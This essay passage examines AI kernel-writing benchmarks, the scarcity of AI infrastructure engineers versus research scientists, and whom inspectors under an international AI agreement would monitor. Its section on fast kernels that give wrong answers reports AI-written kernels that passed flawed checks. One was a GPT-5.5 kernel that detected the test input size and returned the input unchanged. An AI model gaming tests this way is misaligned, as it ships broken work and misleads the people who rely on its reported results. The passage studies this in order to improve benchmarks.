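The matrices in brackets are only 4,096 × 4,096, and each new R can be computed from the previous one as PRPᵀ, without using X. Rounding errors build up, so the expert design updates X once after the second step and recomputes R. This takes four multiplications with the wide matrix instead of ten.

Li and colleagues ran every model twice, the second time with a written explanation of the expert's design that included no code or settings. The scores below are average speedups relative to the first correct kernel that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote, and a failed task counts as 0.5. PyTorch scored 0.056.

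| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| Expert kernels | 2.33 | 2.33 |

GPT-6 Astra beat the experts by 15% without help. That lead probably overstates its skill, because the models had the input sizes in advance and could write a kernel for each, while the experts' software has to handle whatever sizes its users send. The expert code is also public, so it may have been in the models' training data.

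The second column matters more for how quickly techniques spread. With a written explanation like those in DeepSeek's technical reports, Claude Opus 4.8 came within 1% of the experts' average speed. A lab that can buy access to a strong model may no longer need someone who can turn such a report into a fast kernel, at least for one operation on one server. The explanation also raised the number of correct kernels from 21 to 25 of 26 for GLM-5.3 and from 22 to 25 for Kimi K3. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and Scher notes that AI systems in general are harder to detect than human researchers.

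### Fast kernels that give wrong answers

The loop keeps whichever kernel scores best, so it can keep a wrong one if the checks are flawed. KernelBench accepted a result if every number was within a fixed distance of the right one, 0.01 in 16-bit formats. One of its problems is softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 numbers, so the correct values average about 0.0000025, and an array of zeros passes. Agarwal and colleagues found the same flaw in four of 60 problems. In their own tests, one kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and was scored as 283 times as fast as PyTorch. Another applied softmax to pieces of 1,024 numbers, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1, and for two days they thought this kernel was their best result.

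*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Stanford, describes a case that looks more deliberate. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so it leaves KernelBench's test inputs, which were random numbers between 0 and 1, unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input was the size used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. The kernel scored 374 times PyTorch's speed.

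Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative inputs. They also turned on a standard PyTorch setting that runs 32-bit matrix multiplication on the tensor cores. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. The PyTorch setting alone changed the results on 21% of the problems and the hidden tests alone on 12%, so the unfair baseline inflated scores on more problems than cheating did. The models had no feedback from the compiler or the profiler, so the study probably understates what they could do with it.

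A kernel can also get a falsely fast time, for example by storing a result and returning it at the next call. Li and colleagues ban this and test each kernel repeatedly on new inputs. Timing is difficult even when the kernel does all the work. Agarwal and colleagues list ten of their own measurement errors, each of which led to a confident but wrong conclusion. In one case, their timing loop let the GPU's clock slow down between trials, and they withdrew their claim of a speedup that was real. A lab that uses an AI system to write kernels therefore still needs people who can build a reliable test.

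Mathematical proof could replace some of the testing. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) use the theorem prover Z3, which DeepSeek also connected to TileLang, to prove that a Triton kernel gives a token exactly the same result whatever else is in the batch. They choose one kernel for each operation in advance and have not yet tried to prove that two different kernels agree bit for bit, which a lab would want before replacing its own kernel with one written by an AI system. Requiring bit-for-bit agreement would rule out the Muon shortcut, because combining the steps changes the rounding. Li and colleagues accept an error of up to about 1.2% on that task. Someone has to decide how much error the model can tolerate, and that may take a training run.

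### Whole models and clusters

A kernel that is faster when tested alone can still be useless in a real system. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee et al., 2026) covers 384 tasks from 47 types of model and scores each kernel against the one in production software. The researchers gave five AI agents a total of 6,900 hours to optimize the kernels used by 11 of the models. Four of the agents wrote kernels that, in isolation, were on average 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as the production versions.

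When the researchers put the agents' winning kernels unchanged into complete models, only 22 of 110 combinations ran correctly. Most of the failures with a known cause came from compiler conflicts or from input sizes that the isolated tests had not covered. Other kernels passed every check in isolation but still ruined the model's output. For example, one image generator produced only texture. After the researchers removed the faulty kernels, whole models ran at 0.96 to 1.25 times their previous speed. Language models in service stayed within 6% of their previous speed.

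How people organize the loop made a large difference. The KDA agent adds planning and review to the same Claude model that Claude Code uses. In isolation, Claude Code's kernels were at least as good as KDA's. But after the faulty kernels were removed, all 11 models ran correctly with KDA's kernels, while six did with Claude Code's.

The gains are also small because the remaining kernels take little of the time. If an operation takes a share s of the running time and becomes σ times as fast, the saving is

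s(1 − 1/σ)

Agarwal and colleagues recorded a training step of a 14-billion-parameter language model. About 64% of the time went on matrix multiplication and attention kernels that they regard as optimal. Another 16% went on operations that a better kernel could speed up, and they estimate a realistic gain of 2.4% for the whole step.

This estimate may be too low for a lab like DeepSeek, whose engineers matched or beat Nvidia's matrix library with their own kernels. Google DeepMind also reported an improvement in matrix multiplication in 2025, using AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and an automatic test selects the best. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By the formula above, the kernel had taken only about 5% of that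 time. This is the company's own account, and Oliaro and colleagues left such systems out of their comparison partly because the strongest are not public. A 1% saving in a run like V3's would still have been about 27,000 GPU-hours, worth far more than a few dozen kernels cost to generate.

*D2K-Bench* and *FastKernels* test on at most eight GPUs. At the rental price DeepSeek assumed, an hour on V3's 2,048 GPUs cost about $4,100, and some problems appear only after days of training. Results from large runs are also harder to interpret, as Meta found with the slow GPUs in its Llama run. An AI system can't run hundreds of cheap experiments on a fault like that, which may not recur. Labs have used AI for work that can be tested cheaply. In *SLAI T-Rex*, for example, the agent that tuned the largest Ascend kernels used a mathematical solver to choose the tile sizes.

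### Anthropic's hiring test and training-code task

Anthropic has compared its models with applicants for this kind of job. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume, a lead on Anthropic's performance optimization team, describes a take-home test that the company has used since early 2024. Candidates speed up code for a simulated AI chip. More than 1,000 have completed the test, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic, including engineers who brought up its cluster of Amazon's Trainium chips.

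Anthropic has since published the original test. Mintlify's *Welcome to the Performance Challenge* explains that the kernel searches many tree structures in parallel and is scored by the number of clock cycles it takes. At first, candidates had four hours and started from code that took 147,734 cycles. After Claude Opus 4 began to outperform most humans, Anthropic cut the time to two hours and supplied starting code that took 18,532 cycles. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached 1,790 cycles, equal to the best human result in two hours.

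The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants* reports three revisions of the test. The latest version uses unusual constraints modelled on programming puzzles. The account comes from Anthropic and concerns its own product, but the company had little reason to want its hiring test to fail. The simulator gives an exact score immediately, the condition under which the loop works best, and the job includes much that a two-hour test cannot cover. Anthropic kept looking for engineers and changed the test instead of abandoning it.

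Anthropic also measures how much its models can speed up a piece of training code. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, reports that its models made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

These figures are also the company's own, and they depend on how slow the starting code was. Real training runs have much less room for improvement. Meta's Llama run already used about 40% of its chips' peak speed, so perfect kernels could have made it at most about 2.5 times as fast. The series shows how quickly the models improved at this type of task, but it is weak evidence of how much faster Anthropic's own training became.

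### Is research judgement harder to automate?

Anthropic divides building a model into engineering, such as writing code and running infrastructure, and research, which includes deciding what to try. It built a rough score for research judgement from real sessions in early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51%, Opus 4.6 55% and Opus 4.7 59%.

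The research score rose steadily, but much less than the score on training code. The two scales are not comparable, because a score of 51% cannot grow 17-fold. Unlike program speed, the research score also depends on someone's opinion of the right decision, so a developer can more easily train a model to write fast code than to choose good experiments. The evidence is weak and comes mostly from one company, but it suggests that research judgement is being automated more slowly than kernel writing.

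In kernel work, AI models do not seem to be worse at design than at coding. Li and colleagues asked each model for a written plan in a separate run and had another AI model grade the plans and the finished kernels against the expert's design. The plans averaged 67 points out of 100 and the kernels 57, so the models proposed better designs than they built, though their ideas were still incomplete. In a further test on the three strongest models, explaining the expert's algorithm raised kernel speed more on average than the advice on data movement or low-level tricks that the researchers added afterward.

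These designs all leave the model's calculation the same, apart from rounding, but DeepSeek's single-pass kernel for V4.1-Flash required a change to the model. An agent that made such a change would fail any of these benchmarks, because the checks compare its results with the original operation. Someone also has to judge whether the altered model still learns as well, which takes more than a kernel writer's knowledge of the chip.

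## Are engineers scarcer than research scientists?

AI systems may eventually do much of a kernel writer's job, but for now labs still compete for infrastructure engineers. To compare them with research scientists, we can ask four questions about each group:

1. How many people can do the work today?
2. How long would someone else need to learn it?
3. What do employers pay for it?
4. What could a lab use in place of the person?

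The answers to these four questions can differ. For example, few people have kept a 10,000-GPU cluster running, but a lab that rents its GPUs from a cloud company may not need to employ any of them. The evidence on all four questions is thin, and it does not show that engineers as a group are scarcer than scientists. It fits better with the idea that the scarcest people in either job are those who have led very large training runs.

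### Who worked on GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has an unusually detailed breakdown of who did what, but it is more than three years old. It lists 18 core contributors to pre-training, each with a title. Going by the titles, ten worked on infrastructure, including leads for supercomputing, throughput, uptime and stability, hardware correctness, systems and networking, and the kernel language Triton. The other eight were in charge of the optimizer, the architecture, the data or the project as a whole.

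The count of ten out of 18 shows that OpenAI treated infrastructure as at least half of the leadership's work. It is weaker evidence that engineers are scarcer, because infrastructure may split into more separate jobs than architecture does. OpenAI also listed the members of each pre-training team.

| Team | Members |
|---|---|
| Compute cluster scaling | 10 |
| Distributed training infrastructure | 14 |
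| Hardware correctness | 8 |
| Optimization and architecture | 15 |
| Data | 36 |
| Watching over the training run | 24 |

The three infrastructure teams had 25 members between them, compared with 15 for optimization and architecture, though some people were on several teams. By this count the engineers were the larger group, but some specialities had very few people. OpenAI credited one person, who was also the Triton lead, for the kernels that let GPT-4 handle long inputs.

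Later contributor lists are less informative. For o1, a reasoning model from 2024, OpenAI ranked people under the heading "Reasoning Research" by how much they contributed. The leadership group includes three of GPT-4's 18 pre-training leads, but none of the ten with infrastructure titles is in that group or among the 21 "foundational" contributors. The heading probably explains their absence, since the engineers who kept the clusters running would not count as reasoning researchers, though it could instead mean that infrastructure mattered less to o1.

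DeepSeek's contributor lists for V3 and V4 put researchers and engineers under one heading, so an outsider can't tell who wrote the kernels. That heading covers 150 names for V3 and about 270 for V4, sixteen months later. About 120 of the 150 are on the V4 list without the asterisk that marks people who have left.

### Published head-counts

The best-known estimate of how many people are critical to frontier AI development comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the critical group is "likely" in the hundreds.

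The estimate of 5,000 comes from contributor lists. Scher and colleagues added up the names credited on six models, for a total of 2,708: 470 for GPT-5, 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, 559 for Llama 3, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2. They then nearly doubled the total to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which don't publish usable lists.

This method is reasonable for estimating an order of magnitude, but not for anything more precise. Companies decide whom to credit, and Google's list alone makes up 42% of the total. About 50 of the 199 people credited on V3 are data annotators and business staff. The method also doesn't separate engineers from scientists.

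The "hundreds" figure has an even narrower basis. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget for building a frontier model. That is one executive's opinion of whom he would put in charge, not an estimate of how many people have the necessary skills. OpenAI's infrastructure, optimization and architecture teams for GPT-4 had 37 members in total. If most of them have those skills, a handful of similar companies would together have more than 150 such people. Luan was probably thinking of leaders. He didn't distinguish between engineers and research scientists either.

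Daniel Saposnik, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, has suggested a much smaller number for infrastructure. In a conversation about recruitment, he ruled out there being 100, 200 or 300 people who could set up a data centre for AI "in next to no time", and asked whether there were even a dozen who could work at the scale and speed needed to stay at the frontier. The question was rhetorical, and he named no source. Building data centres quickly also involves power supplies, construction and purchasing, and has little to do with writing kernels.

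At the other extreme, Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that the main chip and hardware companies employ around a million. Most of that million don't work on GPU software, but they include the engineers at Nvidia and AMD who write kernels for other companies' models. A count of AI lab staff leaves those engineers out.

### Learning the work

Some infrastructure jobs don't require a background in AI. Anthropic, for example, advertises for performance engineers, who make its models run faster, but lists GPU programming, operating system internals and experience with language models only as things that strong candidates "may also" have. Typical projects include writing kernels for low-precision arithmetic and finding the cause of sudden network delays.

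Engineers in several other industries learn some of the skills that infrastructure work at an AI lab requires. Trading firms need programs and networks that respond within microseconds, and DeepSeek grew out of an investment firm. Game developers write GPU code that has to finish within a fixed fraction of a second. Compiler engineers turn a general program into fast instructions for a particular chip, and people who work on scientific supercomputers divide one calculation among thousands of processors. Many more people could therefore become infrastructure engineers than currently hold the job at an AI lab.

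Some jobs require more, such as writing kernels for TPUs, Google's AI chips. Anthropic wants engineers in that role to have significant experience optimizing machine-learning systems on such hardware. Engineers can still get this experience at many companies, since a kernel runs on one chip and anyone who rents a GPU can practise.

Running a very large cluster is harder to practise. Meta's Llama 3.1 run stopped roughly once per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 64 GPUs would stop about once a month. An engineer there would need years to see as many failures as Meta's team saw in a week, and would never encounter the faults that appear only when thousands of GPUs work in step. Only a few employers can offer that training, so the number of experienced people grows slowly even if there are many good programmers.

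Research scientists face a similar limit. A new scientist can learn the theory at a university and test ideas on small models, but learning to predict which ideas will work at scale requires access to large experiments. Feedback also comes more slowly than in kernel writing. Someone with a strong background can therefore probably become a useful kernel writer sooner than a good judge of experiments, though nobody seems to have measured this.

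Formal requirements are a poor guide to the difference between engineers and research scientists. Hotfix Jobs, a job board, summarizes one of Anthropic's pre-training posts as requiring a master's degree or doctorate in a related field. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining* post accepts a bachelor's degree.

DeepSeek's growth suggests that a lab can absorb newcomers fairly quickly. About 140 of the names on V4's technical list were not on V3's. The lists don't include anyone's previous experience, so we can't tell how much the newcomers had to learn.

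### Pay and hiring

Anthropic publishes salary ranges for both engineers and research scientists. The ranges cover only base pay, and at a company like Anthropic shares can be worth more than the salary.

| Post at Anthropic | Date | Base pay |
|---|---|---|
| Performance engineer | September 2025 | $315,000–560,000 |
| Performance engineer | January 2026 | $350,000–850,000 |
| Performance engineer | April 2026 | $280,000–850,000 |
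| Research engineer or scientist, pre-training | April 2026 | $350,000–850,000 |

The January range comes from Anthropic's own site, and the others come from job boards. One board carried Anthropic's advertisement of September 2025, and another carried Anthropic's *Performance Engineer* (2026). The research range is from Serendipath's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Pre-training* (2026). Copies can be out of date. For example, one copy of the Anthropic advertisement from February 2026 still had the old range for performance engineers.

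In April 2026 the maximum base pay was the same for both jobs, but the minimum was $70,000 lower for performance engineers. The lower minimum might mean that Anthropic had begun to hire less experienced engineers, which would suggest a wider pool of candidates, or it might be a mistake on the job board. Either way, the figures don't show that Anthropic pays more for infrastructure skills than for research skills. Maximum pay for performance engineers rose by half in a few months, so demand for them was growing, but without the research range from September 2025 we can't tell whether scientists' pay rose as much.

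Pay also depends on how much money an engineer can save the company, not only on scarcity. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* puts the cost of pre-training GPT-4.5 at around $200 million, so making that run 1% cheaper is worth $2 million, more than twice a performance engineer's highest base pay. On DeepSeek's $5.6 million run, a 1% saving is worth $56,000. An equally skilled engineer is therefore worth far more to the company with the larger budget, which will offer higher pay even if many people have the skill. Performance engineers at Anthropic also make the finished models cheaper to run for customers, so their pay partly reflects how many customers the company has.

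A post that stays open for a long time can be another sign of scarcity. Anthropic first advertised *Performance Engineer, GPU* (2025) in September 2025 and was still updating the advertisement in August 2026. It may be struggling to find suitable people, or it may be growing and want more even after hiring every suitable person it finds.

Recruiters and lawyers describe a fierce market but don't separate engineers from research scientists. In TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars*, the technology chief of a software company lists the most sought-after specialists as foundation model engineers, distributed systems experts and AI safety researchers. The first two involve at least some infrastructure work. He also says that posts that once took two to three months to fill now take four to six or more. These are one executive's impressions. Goodwin's partners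 report multimillion-dollar signing bonuses, but mainly for the founders and managers of start-ups, whom large companies hire as a team. These offers are far above the advertised salaries and show that companies will pay a great deal for particular people, but not whether those people are valued for the kernels they write, their ideas or their ability to lead.

Departures could also be evidence of which group is scarcer, if labs said what work the people who left had done. DeepSeek marks ten of V4's 270 technical contributors as having left, but the list doesn't separate engineers from scientists, so it can't show which group rivals were trying to hire.

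### Replacing the person

A lab that lacks an engineer can often buy more GPU time instead. Nvidia's public training library ran DeepSeek's V3 about 8% more slowly than DeepSeek's own code. Using it would have added about five days to the 57-day training run and less than $500,000 to its cost, which is below the top annual base salary for a performance engineer at Anthropic.

Before good public code existed, a lab needed many more extra chips to make up for a lack of engineers. Without overlapped communication and 8-bit arithmetic, DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would have taken up to 3.3 times as long, or about six months on the same cluster. A company with a larger cluster could have made up for the slowdown with more chips. DeepSeek could not easily add chips, because export controls limited which ones it could buy. Engineers are therefore hardest to replace at a lab that is short of chips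 and is training a kind of model that public libraries don't yet support well. AI systems that write kernels should make engineers easier to replace even there, at least for work on single chips.

Published research can partly replace a scientist. Any lab can read how V3 balances the load across its experts and copy the method without employing whoever thought of it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, says in Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* that even knowing someone else has done a task makes it "immensely easier".

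A lab can copy last year's ideas, but to be first it needs people who can choose among untested ones. Copying has limits in engineering too, since a new architecture needs new kernels, as V4's sparse attention did. But a public library or a faster chip helps with many future models, whereas a published idea usually offers little further gain by the time everyone has it. By this fourth test, scientists at the frontier seem harder to replace than most engineers.

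### Four views of the bottleneck

People who know the field disagree about what limits a lab's progress, and each of the four main views has good evidence behind it.

One argument that engineers are scarcer is that a lab can't use a research idea if it can't train a model with it, and larger runs break software that used to work. The notes *GPT 4.5* quote Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 with the software it had used for GPT-4. No single cluster was large enough, so his colleagues had to make several work together. Tootoonchian had been GPT-4's lead for systems and networking, which fits the idea that a few experienced people carry this knowledge from one run to the next. Meta's decision to avoid a mixture of experts for the sake of stability also supports the argument that engineers are scarcer.

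This view is strongest for the first run at a new scale, because after that much of the knowledge is in the code. Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pre-training, estimated that five to ten people could now build GPT-4 again, according to Windows Central. He pointed out that the run for GPT-4o, a model of similar quality to GPT-4, had needed far fewer people because it reused much of the work on GPT-4.5.

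Engineers can at most bring a chip up to its rated speed, which would have made Meta's Llama run about 2.5 times faster. The savings from better research ideas have no comparable limit. Most of the gap between Llama 3.1 and V3 came from an architecture that needs fewer operations, and Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques, applied after pre-training, cut the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold. A lab that chooses the wrong experiments wastes its engineers' work, however fast their code is.

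However, good ideas spread quickly through papers and staff who change jobs, so a lab may only need enough judgement to recognize them. Some of these ideas also depend on engineering, as V3's sparse architecture did.

Some jobs at AI labs combine research and engineering. Anthropic advertises a single "Research Engineer/Research Scientist" job, and Hotfix Jobs describes another of the company's pre-training jobs as half research and half engineering, with duties that range from running experiments to answering calls when a training run breaks. GPT-4.5's designers and infrastructure teams jointly chose the model's size and shape, according to *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, an article by Weights & Biases, which sells experiment-tracking software. During that run, a bug in a summation routine silently gave wrong results and took a long time to find. With a bug like this, someone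 who knows only the model or only the software could easily blame the wrong part.

But two specialists who talk to each other can do much of what one person with both skills can, as DeepSeek's two teams did for V3's 8-bit training. Only three of the 37 people on GPT-4's infrastructure, optimization and architecture teams worked on both the engineering and research sides. One of them, Jakub Pachocki, led all of pre-training, so having both skills may matter most for leaders.

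One view is that good people are plentiful enough, and that labs differ in how many experiments they can run and how well they keep what they have learned. Epoch AI notes that the compute OpenAI needs for experiments has been rising, so a cheaper final run does not mean that a model costs less to develop. A team that moves to another company leaves behind its code, its records of failed runs and its colleagues. DeepSeek has kept its unpublished training framework and most of its V3 staff. Paino's estimate of five to ten people also fits this view, because they would be using tools that a much larger group had built.

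DeepSeek is also the best evidence against treating compute as the main constraint, since V3 roughly matched Llama 3.1 with an eighth as many GPUs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that his company was no longer short of compute, which would make people or organisation its main constraint. But this is one executive's account of his company at one time, and a shortage can return as soon as a company plans a larger model.

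## Whom a people-based regime would have to watch

Employers value AI staff for what they can build, whereas an inspector would be interested in people who could reveal something about a forbidden training run or without whom the run would fail. The published proposals for verifying an AI agreement mostly refer to "researchers" and base their head-counts largely on lists of people who build models.

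### What the proposals would check

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed of these proposals. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. V3's pre-training used more than three times the 10²⁴ limit, so the agreement would have banned it.

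Article VIII of the draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would let a lab build a stronger model with the same number of operations. It covers training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Article IX lists three ways for inspectors to check compliance:

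- interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work in neighbouring areas
- keep track of where those people work
- place auditors inside high-risk organizations, such as former AI labs

It is unclear whether Article VIII covers low-level systems engineering. A faster kernel shortens a run without changing the number of operations, so it would not help a lab stay under the cap. It could still count as research that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources" a model needs, and a division of the agreement's technical body would have to decide whether it does. The article does explicitly restrict work on training across many unmonitored sites, and much of that work is systems engineering because the main obstacle is the slow links between GPUs.

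Article IX covers researchers, whereas Article X protects anyone who reports a violation in good faith, including contractors, suppliers and public officials. It also protects their families. Member states would offer these people asylum and would treat any contract that forbids such reports as void.

Scher later catalogued 28 mechanisms for verifying a ban on research. Eight are for finding covert projects, twelve for monitoring declared organizations, five for checking what declared chips are doing, and three for keeping dangerous algorithms and AI systems from spreading. He ranks whistleblowers first among the ways of finding covert projects and suggests rewarding them as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests that at least five employees from different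 divisions periodically sign a statement that their organization does no restricted research.

Scher calls a researcher "high-risk" if their legitimate work resembles restricted research or if they have the relevant expertise and resources. An infrastructure engineer who keeps a large model running for customers would fit that definition, though Scher does not mention this group separately. His population estimates, taken from the draft agreement, range from thousands of people to tens of millions. The highest estimate includes anyone with basic technical knowledge of AI and is based on figures such as the 8 million users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

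*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for detecting secret uses of thousands of chips over several months. Three rely on technology in or around the chips, and three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The people-based layers work because large groups find it hard to keep a secret. Baker and colleagues would let employees see some of what their employer has declared, so that they could recognize a false statement, and have them meet inspectors regularly in person.

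Researchers disagree about how well monitoring people would work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that whistleblower programmes and interviews are "likely to be effective" for a wide range of claims. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider monitoring the relevant people "likely infeasible". A state can show inspectors what a declared team is doing, but it can hardly prove that it has no other teams. It can also choose loyal staff for a secret project, keep everyone else away from it, and threaten the families of anyone who might talk.

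The disagreement depends mainly on who is breaking the rules. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions but accept that interviews could be enough where the stakes are low. A company that hides a project from its own government can't threaten its staff as a security service can, and the staff can turn to that government. People-based checks should therefore work better against companies and small groups than against a determined state.

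None of these proposals treats infrastructure engineers as a separate group to watch. Baker and colleagues come closest. They point out that a violator who used software to fake the evidence inspectors collect from chips would probably need AI researchers and engineers, possibly including some with low-level expertise. They also note that published contributor lists probably leave out people who could report a violation, such as the staff who build and maintain data centres.

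### Three reasons to watch someone

In this debate, a person can be "important" in three ways. They may be scarce, meaning that a forbidden project would fail without them, informed, meaning that they would notice a violation, or visible, meaning that inspectors can find them. A regime that tracks only scarce people could miss the best witnesses. Tracking only visible people could lead it to watch professors, who are easy to find but may be neither scarce nor informed.

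Infrastructure engineers have to be split into two groups here, kernel engineers and the cluster operators who keep the machines, the network and the training job running.

| | Scarce | Informed | Visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research scientists | Yes, if the project needs new methods | Know what the model is for | Yes, through papers and conferences |
| Kernel engineers | Mainly for unusual chips, new designs or faked evidence | Often know only their own part | Partly, through public code |
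| Cluster operators | Only for very large clusters | Know how many chips run, and for how long | Mainly through employers and sites |

How scarce the necessary people are depends on the secret project's goal. A team that wants a better algorithm needs scientists who can choose good experiments, while one that only wants to repeat a published recipe needs far fewer of them.

We can estimate how much difference kernel engineers make. Suppose a state hides 1,000 GPUs and wants to train a sparse model like V3 with 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit. At V3's speed this takes about 810,000 GPU-hours, or 34 days. Without V3's overlapped communication and 8-bit arithmetic it could take up to 3.3 times as long, or about 111 days, which would give inspectors up to 11 more weeks to find the site. But a team that used Nvidia's public library on suitable chips would need only about 37 days. That team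 would still depend on expert kernel engineers, but on ones who had already published their work, so watching them now would not reveal the project.

Kernel engineers become harder to replace when the hardware is unusual. A smuggler may collect a mixture of chips, or spread them over several buildings with slow connections between them, and no public library is tuned for either arrangement. Engineers who can fake a chip's records would also be scarce, and a violator would need them even if speed did not matter.

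A project of this size would rarely have trouble finding operators. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3.1, a run on 1,000 GPUs would be interrupted about once every two days, or some 16 times in total, which a competent team from a cloud company could handle. Only a few people have run clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs, but a cluster that large is much harder to hide.

Different groups would notice different violations. Scientists are the most likely to recognize forbidden research, since a small experiment with a new algorithm looks like any other job to the cluster's operators. A kernel engineer may be asked only to speed up one matrix multiplication, and could do it without knowing what the model is for. Operators see how many chips there are, how much power they draw, and whether one job has occupied thousands of them for weeks.

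An operator's knowledge is also easier to check. If a company has declared 3,000 GPUs and one of its operators looks after 4,000, the operator can tell that the declaration is false without understanding the model. A scientist who suspects that a project has become restricted research would first have to know exactly which research is restricted, and Scher leaves that question open.

**Visibility** follows almost the reverse order. Scientists are easy to find because they sign papers and speak at conferences. Some kernel engineers are just as easy to find, because libraries such as DeepEP list their authors and LMSYS thanks dozens of people by name. Operators leave few public traces, but they work at particular sites for particular employers, and data centres keep records of who enters.

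### Operators as witnesses

There is a strong case that operators are the best witnesses to a hidden cluster or a forbidden large run, the violations most likely to produce a dangerous model quickly. The case is weak for small-scale research, because a few scientists could do a good deal of it without operators. Barnett found that about half of the innovations he studied needed no more than eight H100s.

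Being easy to replace doesn't make an operator a worse witness. High turnover may even help inspectors, because it produces former employees who know what happened at the site and no longer depend on the employer. Data centres also need suppliers, maintenance contractors and several shifts of staff. Baker and colleagues include finance, procurement and legal staff among those who might know of a violation, and these people are no harder to replace than operators.

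The number of witnesses matters a great deal. If each of n people would independently report a violation with probability p, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each participant independently has a 1% chance of exposing a project, one with 300 participants has a 95% chance of exposure and one with 30 has a 26% chance. The true chances are probably lower because real participants are not independent. A state can screen all of them with the same loyalty test, and fear affects them all at once. The calculation still shows why a violator would want a small team, and why an inspector should count everyone who knows enough to report the project, even those with ordinary skills.

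Cloud operators who can't see a customer's code may also know only that a large job is running, not whether it is training a new model or serving an old one. A violator can further limit what operators know by splitting the work across several sites, so that those at each site see only a modest cluster. Baker and colleagues therefore treat personnel as both an independent source and a check on the technical layers, since tampering with the chips or sensors requires someone who could reveal it.

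### What lists built from papers miss

A contributor list is the obvious starting point for a register of AI specialists. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, but the three companies defined the term differently. OpenAI's list includes its own infrastructure leads but not the Microsoft Azure staff whom OpenAI thanked in its report for designing and managing the infrastructure, so an inspector working from the list would have missed those staff.

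Lists from conferences are likely to be worse, because kernel engineers have less reason than scientists to attend AI conferences, and operators have almost none. Lists from public code would fill some of the gap, but they would also include students and hobbyists and miss engineers whose employers publish nothing.

These lists go out of date quickly. A register based on the V3 paper would have missed about half of the team that DeepSeek credited on V4. An agreement would make this worse. Scher's list includes review of papers before publication, and once restricted research is illegal, nobody will publish it under their own name. Inspectors would then depend on employers' records, which they could get from honest companies but not from secret projects.

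### Comparing three watch lists

Nobody has tested such a register, but a rough calculation can show what each choice would cost. Suppose a covert project employs 200 people: 60 scientists, 60 software engineers (including kernel engineers) and 80 operators and other site staff. Inspectors can choose one of three lists:

- authors of AI papers, for which the 70,000 people who attend the top conferences serve as a stand-in
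- the 5,000 or so technical staff of the leading labs
- everyone with experience of large-scale GPU work, including staff at cloud companies, chip makers and scientific computing centres, for which no published count exists and 50,000 is a guess

The shares of the project's staff on each list are also assumptions. Suppose that the checks flag half of the participants they cover and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else each year, and that one inspector can interview 200 people a year.

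| | Authors of papers | Staff of leading labs | Large-scale GPU experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of list | 70,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Scientists covered | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Software engineers covered | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| Operators and site staff covered | 5% | 20% | 70% |
| Participants on the list | 70 of 200 | 82 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Participants flagged | 35 | 41 | 70 |
| Innocent people flagged each year | 700 | 50 | 500 |
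| Inspectors needed | 350 | 25 | 250 |

With these numbers, the list of authors is the worst choice. It covers the fewest participants and produces 20 false alarms for every real one, compared with about 1.2 for the lab list and about seven for the GPU list. The GPU list finds the most participants, but it requires 250 inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, has about 100. That figure comes from *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a Uppsala University post by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari on what past arms control inspections suggest for AI.

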